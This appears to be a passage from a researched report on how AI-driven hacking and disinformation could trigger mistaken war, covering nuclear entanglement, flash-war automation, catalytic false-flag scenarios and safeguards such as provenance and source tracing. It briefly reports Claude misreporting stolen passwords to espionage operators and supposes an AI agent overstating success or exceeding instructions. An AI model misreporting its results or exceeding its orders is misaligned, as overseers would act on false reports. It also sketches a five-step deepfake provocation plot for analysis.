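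Misreading an intrusion would be most dangerous in a network that nuclear and conventional forces share, an overlap specialists call entanglement. *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and Control Capabilities* (Acton, 2018) gives the example of American early-warning satellites, which watch for a nuclear attack but also help missile defences shoot down conventional missiles.

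In a conventional war in Europe, Russia might disable that warning system just to get its conventional missiles through. Washington could conclude that Russia was clearing the way for a nuclear strike.

China and Russia have more reason to fear a disarming first strike. If either found an American program in a shared command network, it might protect its mobile missile launchers by sending them out of their bases. American commanders could mistake that precaution for preparation to fire.

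A country usually cannot tell whether a spy satellite has spotted its hidden launchers. But if it discovers cyber espionage in the network that tracks them, Acton argues, it knows that at least some of its defences have failed, and it may fear that an attack on the launchers is imminent. Malware meant for a conventional unit could also spread into a nuclear system by accident, much as Stuxnet spread beyond Natanz. And a government that believes its rival has highly skilled hackers may suspect an attack when a worn-out component fails, especially if the operators would otherwise take the blame.

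Fear of cyber-attack can make nuclear weapons less safe even in peacetime. Acton notes that a state might remove the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use, in case hackers used them to block an authorised launch. It might also let lower-ranking officers launch if they lost contact with their leaders. One of those officers could then mistake an ordinary communications failure for the start of a war.

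Kroenig and Massa, in *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?* (2021), dispute that entanglement is so dangerous. They argue that the idea that a state must use its nuclear weapons or lose them is false logic, and point out that armed forces have often used systems with both conventional and nuclear roles without causing a nuclear war. A leader who expects to lose some of his nuclear weapons still has a strong reason not to fire the others, since retaliation could destroy his country.

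Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar in May 2024 and destroyed nuclear-capable bombers in June 2025, and Russia did not use nuclear weapons. This suggests that attacks on such targets need not lead to nuclear war. However, Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had little reason to see these attacks as the start of a nuclear first strike. Russia would find it harder to dismiss an American computer program in the same radar network. Even then, Acton considers nuclear threats or further conventional attacks more likely than nuclear use.

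### A worked example: how much an intrusion should alarm a leader

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A leader in a crisis puts the chance of an attack at 20 per cent. Intrusions appear before 90 per cent of attacks, but also in 30 per cent of crises in which no attack is coming.

In a hypothetical set of 100 crises, the enemy would attack in 20, and an intrusion would come first in 18 of those. Of the 80 crises without an attack, 24 would also include an intrusion. A leader who finds an intruder is therefore in one of 42 crises, 18 of which end in an attack, so the estimated chance of an attack rises from 20 to 43 per cent.

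If AI agents made spying so cheap that intrusions appeared in 80 per cent of harmless crises, there would be 64 harmless crises with an intrusion instead of 24. Only 18 of the 82 crises with an intrusion would then end in an attack, or 22 per cent, so finding an intruder would hardly change the leader's estimate of the risk. A clean network would also become less reassuring, because the share of crises without an intrusion that end in an attack would rise from 2 in 58, or 3 per cent, to 2 in 18, or 11 per cent.

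The decision also depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If *p* is the estimated chance of an attack, *S* is the loss from striking an enemy who was not going to attack, and *W* is the loss from waiting for an attack that does come, then striking first has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *S* and waiting has an expected loss of *p* × *W*. Striking first therefore has the lower expected loss only if *p* is greater than *S*/(*S* + *W*).

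If *S* is 150 and *W* is 100, the threshold is 60 per cent, and a leader whose estimate is 43 per cent will wait. But if an automated attack could cripple the country's forces within minutes, waiting wrongly would do more harm. Raising *W* to 300 lowers the threshold to 33 per cent, and the same leader would strike.

| | Slow attacks (threshold 60%) | Fast attacks (threshold 33%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless intrusions uncommon (estimate 43%) | Wait | Strike |
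| Harmless intrusions common (estimate 22%) | Wait | Wait |

Automation can raise or lower the danger, depending on whether it does more to speed up attacks or to make harmless intrusions routine. A leader who hasn't noticed the growth in automated spying would still put the probability of an attack at 43 per cent when the correct figure was 22, and might start a war because of that error alone. Intrusions could also become routine in ordinary networks but remain rare in nuclear ones, where finding an intruder would be as alarming as before.

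Real leaders have more than two options. They can expel the intruder, put their forces on alert or call the other government. They also have no reliable figures for the formula, because major powers rarely attack each other.

### When machines respond before people can

Governments already give up some review for speed. In 2018 Donald Trump replaced Obama's approval process for cyber operations with one that let military commanders act more quickly. Buchanan and Cunningham quote a general who said that under the old system "anyone could stop the process along the way".

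Automation could remove human review. Edward Snowden said in 2014 that the NSA was developing a program called MonsterMind, which would detect foreign cyber-attacks and could strike back without human involvement. He worried that it might hit an innocent country if the real attacker had hijacked computers there. The NSA did not confirm his account.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, calls the extreme case a "flash war", in which two countries' automated systems react to each other so quickly that the fighting escalates before anyone can step in. The term comes from the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and then largely recovered within about half an hour.

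During the crash, an investment fund was using a program to sell E-Mini contracts, whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. The program based its selling rate on trading volume, regardless of price. Automated traders rapidly passed the contracts among themselves, which increased the volume, so the program sold faster. It sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

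The exchange's software then halted trading in the contracts for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover, although the fund's program kept selling for several more minutes. The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), urged regulators to require similar pauses in other markets.

A flash war could be harder to stop than the flash crash because no authority can halt two hostile states the way an exchange can halt trading. Damage in a war also tends to provoke retaliation, whereas falling prices attract bargain hunters, whose buying can slow the fall.

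A flash war would be much harder to start than a flash crash in a financial market. Trading programs can all reach the same market immediately, whereas Buchanan and Cunningham thought that a state that began preparing a serious cyber-attack during a crisis would almost certainly be too late. That may have become less true since 2020, because AI agents can now take over a test network in hours. Even so, two defensive programs that knocked each other's computers offline would not automatically start armed conflict unless somebody had connected them to weapons and given them permission to fire.

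Even without automatic retaliation, fast attacks could do harm by rushing leaders' decisions. AI Frontiers points out that leaders tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials proposed many of the most dangerous options in the first days and had time to discard them. AI could also help leaders manage a crisis. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) allows that the benefits of better early-warning and communication tools might outweigh the harm from AI-generated disinformation.

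The mobilisation timetables of 1914 are an older example of speed making it more dangerous to wait. Germany planned to defeat France before Russia, whose army was larger but slower to assemble, could bring its full strength to the front. Each day that Russia mobilised and Germany did not made that plan less likely to work, so German generals pressed for action once Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July. In the worked example, this corresponds to a rise in *W*.

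On 1 August the Kaiser briefly hoped that France would stay out and wanted to send the whole army east. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told him it was too late to change the plan.

The generals also believed that modern weapons favoured the attacker, a belief scholars call the cult of the offensive. Four years of trench warfare proved them wrong. Contributors to an ISSF discussion of Buchanan's book mention this case as a common example of the security dilemma, and AI Frontiers describes a similar belief today that AI rewards whoever strikes first. Buchanan said in 2017 that almost everyone thought the attacker had the advantage in cyberspace. Such a belief can make leaders more willing to strike even if it is false.

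The outbreak of war in 1914 is a poor model for a war that starts at machine speed, because mobilisation took days and leaders intervened in it. Tsar Nicholas II approved general mobilisation on 29 July, cancelled it that evening after a telegram from the Kaiser, and approved it again the next day. The German general in charge of the railway division later wrote a book to prove that the army could have turned east after all.

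Mobilisation was also public, and for Germany it meant almost immediate war, because its plan required troops to seize the Belgian city of Liège within days. A program hidden in a network does not commit its owner to fight, and the victim can remove it without using force.

### How a third party could start a war between two others

A catalytic war is one that a third party provokes between two other states. During the Cold War, some American strategists feared that China might fire nuclear weapons at one or both superpowers and leave them to blame each other. Acton calls that fear absurd, because a nuclear war between the superpowers would have been a disaster for China too.

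He thinks a catalytic war could plausibly happen today, but by accident. China, Russia and North Korea all have reasons to break into American nuclear networks. In a crisis with one of them, the United States might find a program planted there by another and blame the country it was already confronting.

Johnson examines deliberate versions in an article for the Modern War Institute. In one scenario, a hidden attacker convinces each of two nuclear-armed states that the other has attacked it. A third party could also combine an intrusion with a false story, in a more elaborate version of what the hackers did to Qatar in 2017:

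1. A group that wants countries A and B to fight breaks into B's air-defence network through hijacked servers in A, and leaves code copied from A's best-known hackers.
2. It makes the intrusion just noisy enough for B to find.
3. It releases a fabricated video in which A's generals discuss a surprise attack.
4. B's analysts treat the video as confirmation of what they found in the network, and B puts its forces on alert.
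5. A's leaders, who know that they have done nothing, see B's alert as preparation for an unprovoked attack.

In the worked example, B's leader raised the estimated chance of an attack from 20 to 43 per cent after finding the intruder, because intrusions were three times as common before attacks as in harmless crises. If the leader thinks the same is true of such videos and treats this one as separate evidence, the estimate rises to 69 per cent, above even the higher threshold for striking first. But the same group carried out the intrusion and made the video, so the video is not separate evidence and the estimate should stay at 43 per cent.

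Some obvious checks could expose the plot. A could contact B and deny everything, though B might not believe it. B could look for physical signs of an attack, such as troops near the border or aircraft being armed, which are much harder to fake than a video. If B discovered the truth, both countries would have a strong reason to punish the group responsible.

Johnson acknowledges that no catalytic nuclear war has ever happened. An attempt to start one would probably have a better chance against a nuclear state with few satellites of its own, such as North Korea, than against the United States, which could quickly check a false report that missiles were leaving their bases.

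## Whether cyber operations have led to military escalation

States have hacked each other for more than 30 years, and there is no confirmed case of a cyber operation leading one state to attack another with military force. Anyone who fears that automated hacking could start a war has to explain why ordinary hacking has not. Some researchers argue that hacking even makes war less likely, because it gives governments a way to respond to a provocation without military force. The evidence for this is fairly strong in everyday rivalry but thin in crises between nuclear powers, where a mistake would do the most harm.

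### What rival states did between 2000 and 2014

The political scientists Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness built the best-known record of hacking between hostile states for their book *Cyber Strategy* (2018). They searched public sources for malicious interference with code or hardware between pairs of long-standing rivals, such as the United States and Iran, from 2000 to 2014. They found no correlation between these operations and escalation to a crisis or war, according to a critique published by the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the US government (Fischerkeller, 2021, *What Do We Know about Cyber Operations During Crises?*).

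Borghard and Lonergan (2019), in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation*, cite another result from the same research. Rivals tended to respond only to minor incidents, and their responses were usually within one step of the original on a scale of severity, so they were roughly matching each other rather than escalating.

The researchers could not count operations that both sides kept secret. They probably missed little escalation as a result, because an air strike is much harder to conceal than a hack, although a government could conceal its reason for the strike. A more serious problem is that governments may choose hacking when they already want to avoid a war. The lack of escalation would then be due more to their intentions than to the safety of hacking.

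When a government does want a war, hacking can come first. Russian hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The hack did not cause the invasion, which Russia had been preparing for months, but a defender who had learned from past data to treat intrusions as harmless would have badly misjudged this one.

### Why hacking is a poor way to escalate

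Borghard and Lonergan attribute the lack of escalation to the practical limits of cyber weapons. Because a serious cyber-attack takes so long to prepare, a government that has just suffered one may have nothing suitable to hit back with. Cyber weapons also go out of date. Paul Nakasone, then head of US Cyber Command, said in 2019 that its tools rarely lasted six months, whereas a guided bomb can stay usable for 15 years.

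Each exchange also shows defenders what to repair, so attackers have to stop and find another way in. These pauses give leaders time to calm down and talk. States can avoid the first delay by breaking in before a crisis, as Russian hackers apparently did with American infrastructure. Borghard and Lonergan accept this, but doubt that a state could keep its access through several rounds of attack and repair.

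The damage is usually limited too. In 2015, hackers cut off power to 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. Hurricane Sandy left more than 8.5 million people in the eastern United States without power in 2012, some of them for weeks, and about 50 people died because of the outages. Even a cyber-attack that caused outages on that scale might kill fewer people than a small bombing campaign.

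In 2019, Borghard and Lonergan wrote that nobody had reportedly died as a direct result of a cyber-attack. In 2025, a London hospital trust said that a 2024 criminal attack on its blood-testing supplier had contributed to a patient's death. But one death that took a year to confirm does not create the public anger that a bombing does.

An attacker who uses a cyber weapon may also lose it, along with a valuable source of intelligence, because the victim can find the program and close the security gap it used. Identifying the attacker takes time, and a victim who publishes the proof may reveal how its own spies work. Leaders may accept these losses when the stakes are high enough, so this restraint is weakest in a serious crisis.

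Hacking is unlikely to escalate to military force. Cyber-attacks have not caused the bloodshed that makes voters demand revenge, so leaders have little to gain by responding with missiles. Borghard and Lonergan admit that some governments may not distinguish so sharply between destroying data and killing people.

### Israel, Albania and the United States

On 5 May 2019, the second day of heavy fighting between Israel and the Palestinian armed group Hamas, Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas's cyber unit. The unit had just attempted a cyber-attack on Israel, which Israel said it had stopped before the bombing. Hundreds of rockets had also landed in Israel, so the hackers were at most a minor reason for the air campaign, although many commentators described the bombing as the first immediate military response to hacking. A ceasefire began the next morning.

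Borghard and Lonergan found only one other case, the American drone campaign against the Islamic State in 2015, which killed one of the group's best-known hackers. Both targets were armed groups with little ability to retaliate, and neither strike widened the conflict.

In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike minutes before it was due, saying a general had told him it would kill about 150 people, which he thought was out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The United States instead launched a cyber-attack on a database that Iran used to plan attacks on oil tankers. Iran did not respond with force.

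Jensen and Valeriano consider this a clear example of an "offramp", a way for a government to respond without moving closer to war. But Trump said he cancelled the strike because of the expected deaths, so he might have done so even if a cyber operation had not been an option. The calm also did not last. In September a drone and missile attack damaged Saudi oil facilities, and the United States blamed Iran. In January 2020 the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, and Iran then fired missiles at American troops in Iraq.

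In July 2022 hackers working for the Iranian government shut down Albanian public services and destroyed data, apparently because Albania shelters an Iranian opposition group. In September Albania expelled Iran's diplomats and became the first state known to have cut diplomatic relations over a cyber-attack. Within days, Iranian hackers disrupted Albania's border computer systems.

Albania, a NATO member, considered asking its powerful allies to treat the attack as an attack on them all, but decided not to. It did not seek a military response even though it was confident about who was responsible. However, Albania could not have fought Iran alone, so its choice is weak evidence of what the United States or China would do.

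In the recent wars with Iran, hacking has accompanied military attacks without causing them. In June 2025, a group that many researchers link to Israel attacked an Iranian bank and a cryptocurrency exchange, several days after Israel started bombing. The war of 2026 also began with a planned air campaign. No clear case has emerged of a cyber operation during that war provoking a military attack that would not otherwise have happened. Such a case would be hard to identify, because both sides already had many other reasons to strike.

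### Whether people treat a cyber-attack as a different kind of attack

In 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested whether there is a firebreak between hacking and bombing, meaning that people react less strongly to a cyber-attack than to a physical attack that does the same damage. They asked Americans how their country should respond to an attack on a US power plant. Some read that the attackers had used a computer, while others read about conventional or nuclear weapons. People were less willing to retaliate with force after a cyber-attack, even when they thought the damage was comparable.

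The Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (Jensen and Valeriano, 2019) reports a survey of about 1,000 adults in each of three countries. Respondents read about a crisis between two fictional nuclear-armed rivals, Green and Purple. The researchers randomly varied whether a cyber incident had helped trigger the crisis, then asked whether Green should de-escalate, respond in proportion or escalate.

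| Country | Wanted to escalate after a cyber incident | Wanted to escalate with no cyber incident |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 9.7% | 10.0% |
| Russia | 16.2% | 15.4% |
| Israel | 5.6% | 5.4% |

The cyber incident made almost no difference in any country. Jensen and Valeriano also varied whether people could choose cyber operations as a response. Among Americans who wanted a proportional response, 42 per cent picked a show of military force when they had no cyber options, compared with 27 per cent when they did. Some of that fall probably came from having more options to choose from, because the share who picked sanctions also fell, from 48 to 36 per cent.

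In the same survey, however, 24 of the 77 Russians who wanted to escalate and could use cyber operations chose to attack the other side's nuclear command system. The number is small, but such an attack would not be a mild alternative to war.

Officials have behaved cautiously in war games. Fischerkeller describes six games held at the US Naval War College between 2011 and 2016, each with 150 to 200 American experts and senior leaders. In five of them, players used offensive cyber operations only after they had started conventional attacks, because they worried that hacking could lead to nuclear war. The surveys also found restraint, but for nearly the opposite reason, which was that respondents thought hacking was mild. Leaders who hold back because they find cyber-attacks frightening may also be frightened when they suffer one.

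Booth and Reddie found that players of their game, Tantalus, rarely threaten retaliation for hacking. They designed the game to measure whether threats prevent attacks, which is hard to judge from real events. When a country threatens its rival and no attack follows, outsiders cannot tell whether the threat worked or the rival never meant to attack. In Tantalus, each player chooses an action, sees the other players' threats, and may then change the action, so the researchers can count the attacks that threats prevented.

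Threats to retaliate by hacking were less likely than nuclear threats to change a player's mind. This fits Borghard and Lonergan's view that cyber weapons do too little harm to be frightening. Booth and Reddie still find it somewhat reassuring that threats can deter hacking, since AI is making hacking easier for newcomers. But a threat works only if the attacker expects the victim to identify him, and AI may make that less likely.

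### The game in which players could disable nuclear weapons

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) found a very different danger when they let players in a wargame attack the networks that control nuclear weapons. They ran the game with 580 people in 115 teams, in places including the Naval War College, Thailand and Argentina. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour had seized a disputed region. In the second, it invaded and prepared its nuclear forces.

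The researchers gave some teams a cyber weapon that would probably stop the enemy from launching nuclear weapons. They warned other teams that the enemy had such a weapon. A third group received both the weapon and the warning, and a fourth received neither.

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first scenario | Used nuclear weapons in the second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber weapon only | 41% | 21% |
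| Cyber weapon and a weakness of its own | 38% | 11% |
| Weakness only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

None of the teams with only a weakness used nuclear weapons, although many theorists had expected them to be the most dangerous. Many players in that position became more cautious because they doubted that their own weapons would work. The groups were small, with about 29 teams each, so 21 per cent is only about six teams. But the absence of any panic launch is evidence against the simplest version of the argument that leaders will use their weapons for fear of losing them.

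Schneider and colleagues found that overconfidence was the greater danger. In the second scenario, 39 of the 43 teams that planned to attack the enemy's nuclear forces included a cyber-attack on its nuclear command system. Many combined it with air strikes or commando raids. They apparently believed that hacking would keep the enemy's missiles on the ground long enough to destroy them.

The players had little reason for this confidence. The researchers had described the weapon and the weakness in almost the same words, with the same warnings about uncertainty, yet players tended to trust the weapon and play down the weakness. About 30 per cent of the teams without the weapon still included one in their plans for the second scenario.

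The weakness also led some teams to give junior commanders permission to launch nuclear weapons, or to hand the decision to an automatic system, so that they could still retaliate. Acton had warned that fear of hacking might make governments loosen their control in this way. One team told its commanders to launch in response to a successful cyber-attack on the command system, even if no nuclear weapon had landed. Under those orders, a computer fault mistaken for an attack could have started a nuclear war.

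Schneider and her colleagues made the cyber weapon more powerful than a real one is likely to be, reasoning that if even this had no effect, weaker weapons would have none either. It did have an effect, so the results apply mainly to leaders who believe, rightly or wrongly, that they have a similar weapon. The teams also had no live opponent, so nobody played the government that discovers an attack on its nuclear command system and has to decide what it means, when a misreading would do the most damage.

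### When the public wants revenge

*Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (2022), by Ryan Shandler, Daphna Canetti and their colleagues, found that cyber-attacks produced strong public support for retaliation only when they killed people. Participants in the United States, Britain and Israel watched simulated television reports of cyber and conventional terrorist attacks. The deaths increased support for retaliation more by making viewers angry than by making them afraid.

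People may have tolerated cyber-attacks because the attacks have killed almost nobody, rather than because they were carried out by computer. If so, past military restraint may not hold after a more harmful attack. One that shut down hospitals for weeks could create pressure for military retaliation that earlier attacks did not.

In an experiment for *Responding to Uncertainty* (2023), Kathryn Hedgecock and Lauren Sukin found that public support for retaliation depended heavily on how sure the government said it was about who had carried out an attack. Leaders therefore have a domestic reason to wait for good evidence, but if they already want to strike, they also have a reason to overstate their certainty. American officials overstated theirs after the Gulf of Tonkin incident, when they presented a doubtful report as fact.

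A denial can reduce support for retaliation even if it isn't very believable. The *Appendix to Denying the Obvious* gives the results of three survey experiments in which Americans read that a foreign navy had sunk two US oil tankers and that the evidence pointed to a particular country. Half then read that the country admitted the attack, and half that it denied it.

The denial lowered support for escalation by about 14 points on a 100-point scale when the country was Iran, and by 20 points when it was Qatar, which has better relations with the United States. In both cases, doubt about who was responsible explained more of the effect than concern for America's reputation or a sense of insult did. In the third experiment, satellite images and foreign intelligence also pointed to Iran, and the denial lowered support by only 3 points, which may have been due to chance.

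These experiments were about ships, but hackers can usually deny an attack more easily than a navy can. They may also leave less evidence that an ordinary voter can understand, because most people can look at a satellite picture of a warship but have to take an expert's word for what a piece of code proves.

*Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026) compared how US military cadets responded to openly military attacks and to attacks that a government could deny because it had used hackers or an allied armed group. The deniable attacks made cadets more likely to escalate, but their preferred responses were milder. The study had 735 participants, according to the Peace Research Center Prague's *Research on gray-zone conflicts*.

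Sukin and Hedgecock explain this by comparing escalation to a ladder on which each rung is a more violent act. After an attack on the bottom rung, a country can climb a little to discourage further attacks and still be far from a major war. Near the top, another step could be catastrophic, so leaders have more reason to stop. The explanation makes sense, but their definition of escalation may account for part of the result. A limited missile strike is a step up from a hack but might be a step down from an air raid, so the same response can count as escalation in one case and restraint in the other.

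Both studies found that denial reduces how violent a response people want, which is the finding that matters most for the risk of a major war. The cadets' readiness to escalate by one step is still a concern if attacks become frequent. A country that responds slightly harder to each of ten deniable attacks could end up using a level of force it would never have chosen in a single step.

### Why the evidence may be too reassuring

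Fischerkeller's main criticism is that the incident data cover rivalry, not crises. In a crisis, leaders see a high chance of war and feel short of time. Even military disputes often fall short of that description. One study classified 62 per cent of them as crises, and another, which also required leaders to feel time pressure and a threat to basic values, put the figure at 23 per cent. He argues that none of the cyber disputes in the data qualifies. The finding that hacking rarely starts a crisis therefore does not show whether hacking is safe once a crisis has begun.

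He also identifies a flaw in the claim that cyber options calm people down. Participants in Jensen and Valeriano's research said whether they wanted to escalate before they saw their possible responses. People who already wanted to calm the crisis then chose cyber operations that the researchers had labelled as calming. Nobody tested whether the other side would see them that way. This criticism does not apply to the table of responses above, because people knew about the cyber incident when they answered. However, the table supports only the claim that such an incident did not make them more aggressive.

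Fischerkeller thinks that even a cyber-attack that the attacker can undo might be dangerous in a crisis, though others had praised such attacks as a gentle warning. He argues that an opponent could interpret the gentleness as a lack of will and push harder. Jervis associated that kind of mistake with the Second World War. The argument is plausible, but Fischerkeller has no more direct evidence for it than the optimists have for theirs.

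The small number of real crises limits what anyone can conclude about escalation. Suppose that rivals have hacked each other 300 times in peacetime without a war. If each incident had carried an independent 1 per cent risk of war, the chance of avoiding war every time would be only about 5 per cent, so the true risk is probably below 1 per cent. But suppose that one nuclear power has hacked another in only five serious crises, all of which ended peacefully. Even if each crisis had carried a 45 per cent risk of war, the chance of five peaceful endings would still be about 5 per cent, so five cases can rule out only very high risks.

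Automation also makes the first calculation less reassuring. If AI agents raised the number of incidents to 3,000 a year, and each had a one in 3,000 chance of starting a war, there would be an average of one war a year. That risk per incident is far too small to detect in a record of 300 incidents. The risks would not really be independent, but a long peaceful record with few attacks is still a poor guide to what would happen if attacks became much more frequent.

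Hackers on both sides attacked websites during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, and the two countries still agreed to a ceasefire. This is only a partial test of whether cyber operations lead to escalation, because defacing a website is much less provocative than placing a program in a nuclear command system.

People in games and surveys are not national leaders, either. More than a third of the players in the cyber-nuclear game came from private industry or the military, about a quarter were academics, and only 16 per cent considered themselves nuclear experts. A real president would have better advice and would know that millions of people might die, which should encourage caution. He might also be exhausted, afraid of looking weak and convinced that his own hackers are the best in the world. It isn't clear whether he would be more or less cautious than the players.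 Booth and Reddie reply that the alternative may be no data at all. That is a fair reason to run the games, but not to trust their exact percentages.

### Which causes of restraint automation weakens

Cyber-attacks have often been slow to prepare, and automation weakens this practical limit on escalation more than any other. American investigators found that Iran's hackers had been inside Albanian government networks for about 14 months before they attacked. AI agents can now do some of this preparation in hours. A government that wants to retaliate may therefore find a suitable target within days, which would give its leaders less time to change their minds.

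Automated attacks will still face some delays. A program cannot reach a computer that has no outside connection unless somebody carries it in or tampers with the equipment before delivery. Factories, power stations and military units often use customised systems that outsiders know little about. Defenders may also use AI to find and close gaps before attackers exploit them. Automation should speed up attacks on ordinary companies and ministries much more than attacks on nuclear missiles.

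Automation does not make a single cyber-attack more violent. But cyber-attacks have done limited damage partly because even the most capable states lacked the skilled people to keep up attacks on many important targets at once. One operator with 20 AI agents could attempt it. The result would probably be more disruption than destruction, but many people would die in a country that lost its power, banking and hospitals together for a fortnight. The attackers would then have crossed the threshold that mattered in Shandler and Canetti's experiments, which was causing deaths.

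Generative AI may lead states to use their cyber weapons more freely, because a state that can quickly find a new way into a network has less reason to save the one it has. States will probably still be able to deny their attacks, and may even find it easier, now that an undergraduate with an AI agent can attack as skilfully as some intelligence services. Deniability should reduce public demands for severe retaliation. But it may also encourage more states to attack, and the cadets' answers suggest that the victims would often respond with slightly more severe attacks.

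People treat hacking differently from killing whether a person or a machine did the hacking, so automation should not weaken this barrier to escalation. Automation has weakened some human control, since people already approve many AI-run intrusions after a few minutes' review, but a leader still has to order a military attack. As long as governments keep cyber defences separate from weapons, an AI agent that exceeds its instructions can cause a crisis but cannot launch a military attack.

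The cyber-nuclear game gives two reasons to worry about that separation. First, players who felt vulnerable to hacking chose to give up human control, and better AI hackers will make more governments feel vulnerable. The second reason is overconfidence. Claude told the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign that it had passwords that did not work. If a military AI agent wrongly reported with the same confidence that it had disabled an enemy's missiles, a leader who believed it might order the air strikes planned to follow.

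## Measures that could prevent a mistaken war

Several things have to go wrong before false information or a misread intrusion leads to war, so preventing any one of them may be enough. In the earlier three-step illustration, halving the chance of any one step would reduce the risk from one in eight to one in sixteen. Measures that act late in the sequence catch more kinds of error. A commander who insists on a second source can catch a deepfake, a chatbot's mistake or an honest misreading, whereas labels on AI-made video help only with that kind of false information.

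| Step towards war | Measures that might block it |
|---|---|
| A false story or video reaches the public | Provenance records, moderation by platforms, limits on governments' own deepfakes |
| People believe it | AI labels, early release of intelligence |
| An analyst or leader believes a false report | Source tracing, independent confirmation, limits on AI-written reports |
| An automated intrusion goes too far | Human approval, built-in limits, avoidance of nuclear networks |
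| The victim misreads the intrusion | Hotlines, disclosure by AI developers, incident agreements |

### Fakes aimed at the public

A provenance record is a signed history attached to a picture or video. A camera that supports C2PA, the main standard, computes a short code from the image and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can later recompute the code and check the signature. If somebody has secretly altered the image, the codes will not match.

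Signed recordings would mainly help an honest government against the liar's dividend. A state that had shot down an airliner by mistake could release recordings signed at the time. But a signature cannot show that a scene was genuine, since soldiers could stage an atrocity in front of a certified camera. In 2025 Nikon withdrew its certificates after a photographer found that one of its cameras would sign an image it had not taken. A missing provenance record also proves little, because most footage from war zones has none and many platforms hide or delete the records. *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI video with a provenance record to eight platforms in October 2025, and only YouTube told viewers anything about its origin.

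Labels are simpler, and the European Union's AI Act requires them for some AI-generated content. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested labels on 1,601 Americans. Each participant read a message that GPT-4o had written supporting one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student-athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

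The messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Although 94.6 per cent of those who saw the AI label believed it, the message moved them about as much as the unlabelled version moved others. The difference was 0.11 points (95 per cent confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so a large protective effect is very unlikely. Messages labelled as AI-written were also about as persuasive overall as those labelled as human-written, though older participants responded about 3 points less to the AI-labelled ones.

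The experiment is good evidence that labelling AI-written arguments will not make them less persuasive, but weaker evidence about labelling deepfakes. Gallegos and colleagues had corrected the factual errors in the messages, so readers had no particular reason to reject them after learning that an AI wrote them. A label on footage of a massacre, however, gives viewers reason to doubt that the massacre happened.

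Other research on labels has had mixed results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment by Teigen and colleagues in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from an AI rather than a human. In another study, people thought an AI adviser less competent but were just as willing to use its advice. People may think less of an AI's argument and still be persuaded by it.

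Platforms can slow a false story without tracing its origin. Slaughter and colleagues found in 2025 that reposts of a misleading post on X fell by nearly half once a Community Note appeared. But posts spread fastest in their first hours, before volunteers have agreed on a note, so the reduction over a post's lifetime was much smaller. WhatsApp's forwarding limits take effect earlier, though they also slow true warnings. In 2020 WhatsApp stopped users from sending a heavily forwarded message to more than one chat at a time, and it reported a 70 per cent fall in such messages.

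Governments can also abuse emergency moderation. During the fighting with Pakistan in May 2025, India ordered X to block more than 8,000 accounts, including those of news organisations, according to the company.

Democratic governments will be tempted to make their own deepfakes in wartime. Brookings proposes a code of conduct for these governments, and a "Deepfakes Equities Process" in which several US agencies would weigh the risks before using a deepfake against a high-profile target. Such a review might stop an intelligence agency from carelessly causing a crisis. It would do much less to restrain a president who wanted to deceive the public, which was the more common problem in the historical cases.

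### Releasing intelligence early

Before the invasion of Ukraine, the United States and Britain tried to expose Russian deceptions in advance. On 3 February 2022, American officials said that Russia was planning to film a fake Ukrainian attack, with corpses and actors playing mourners. Two weeks later, Russian-backed separatist leaders announced an emergency evacuation in videos supposedly recorded that day. Metadata showed that the leaders had recorded the videos two days earlier.

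The warnings did not prevent the invasion, and probably could not have if Putin had already decided on it. They may have made his pretexts less convincing abroad and helped Ukraine's allies agree quickly on sanctions, but nobody can observe how those allies would have behaved without the warnings.

This method works only if the intelligence is right and people trust it. After the false claims about Iraq, a reporter had good reason to ask the State Department for evidence of the planned film. The department declined to provide any because doing so might have revealed its source.

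### Checking a report before acting on it

Source tracing means recording where each claim in a report came from, so that a reader can return to the raw material. American intelligence agencies adopted stricter standards for this after the Iraq war, partly because of a failure involving a defector other than Curveball. In May 2002 the Defense Intelligence Agency warned that this man had fabricated information, but nobody withdrew the reports that relied on him, and his claims about mobile laboratories still appeared in Colin Powell's speech nine months later. Software could help by finding every report that cites a discredited source.

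A government could also restrict intelligence reports written by AI. In October 2024 the Biden administration issued National Security Memorandum 25, and accompanying guidance barred agencies from circulating analysis based solely on AI output without warning readers. The Trump administration has since revoked the memorandum, a decision the three senators criticised in their letter about the Chinese ship. The rule might not have covered the ship report, because a human analyst had chosen the material and asked the questions. A better rule would require a warning whenever AI had supplied an important conclusion.

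According to IANS, the senators want standards to ensure that no circulated intelligence report contains an AI-generated error. No agency could guarantee that, just as none can guarantee reports free of human error. An agency could more realistically forbid an armed operation until a person who did not write the report has read the original evidence and found support for the report in an unrelated source.

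The American military already looks for confirmation of missile warnings from two kinds of sensor, such as heat-detecting satellites and ground radars. This is the best-supported measure considered here, because similar comparisons helped expose the false alarms of 1979 and 1983. In the formula for striking first, the loss from waiting (*W*) is small for a ship that will be at sea for days, so a commander can demand strong evidence.

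### What the Pentagon changed after the ship incident

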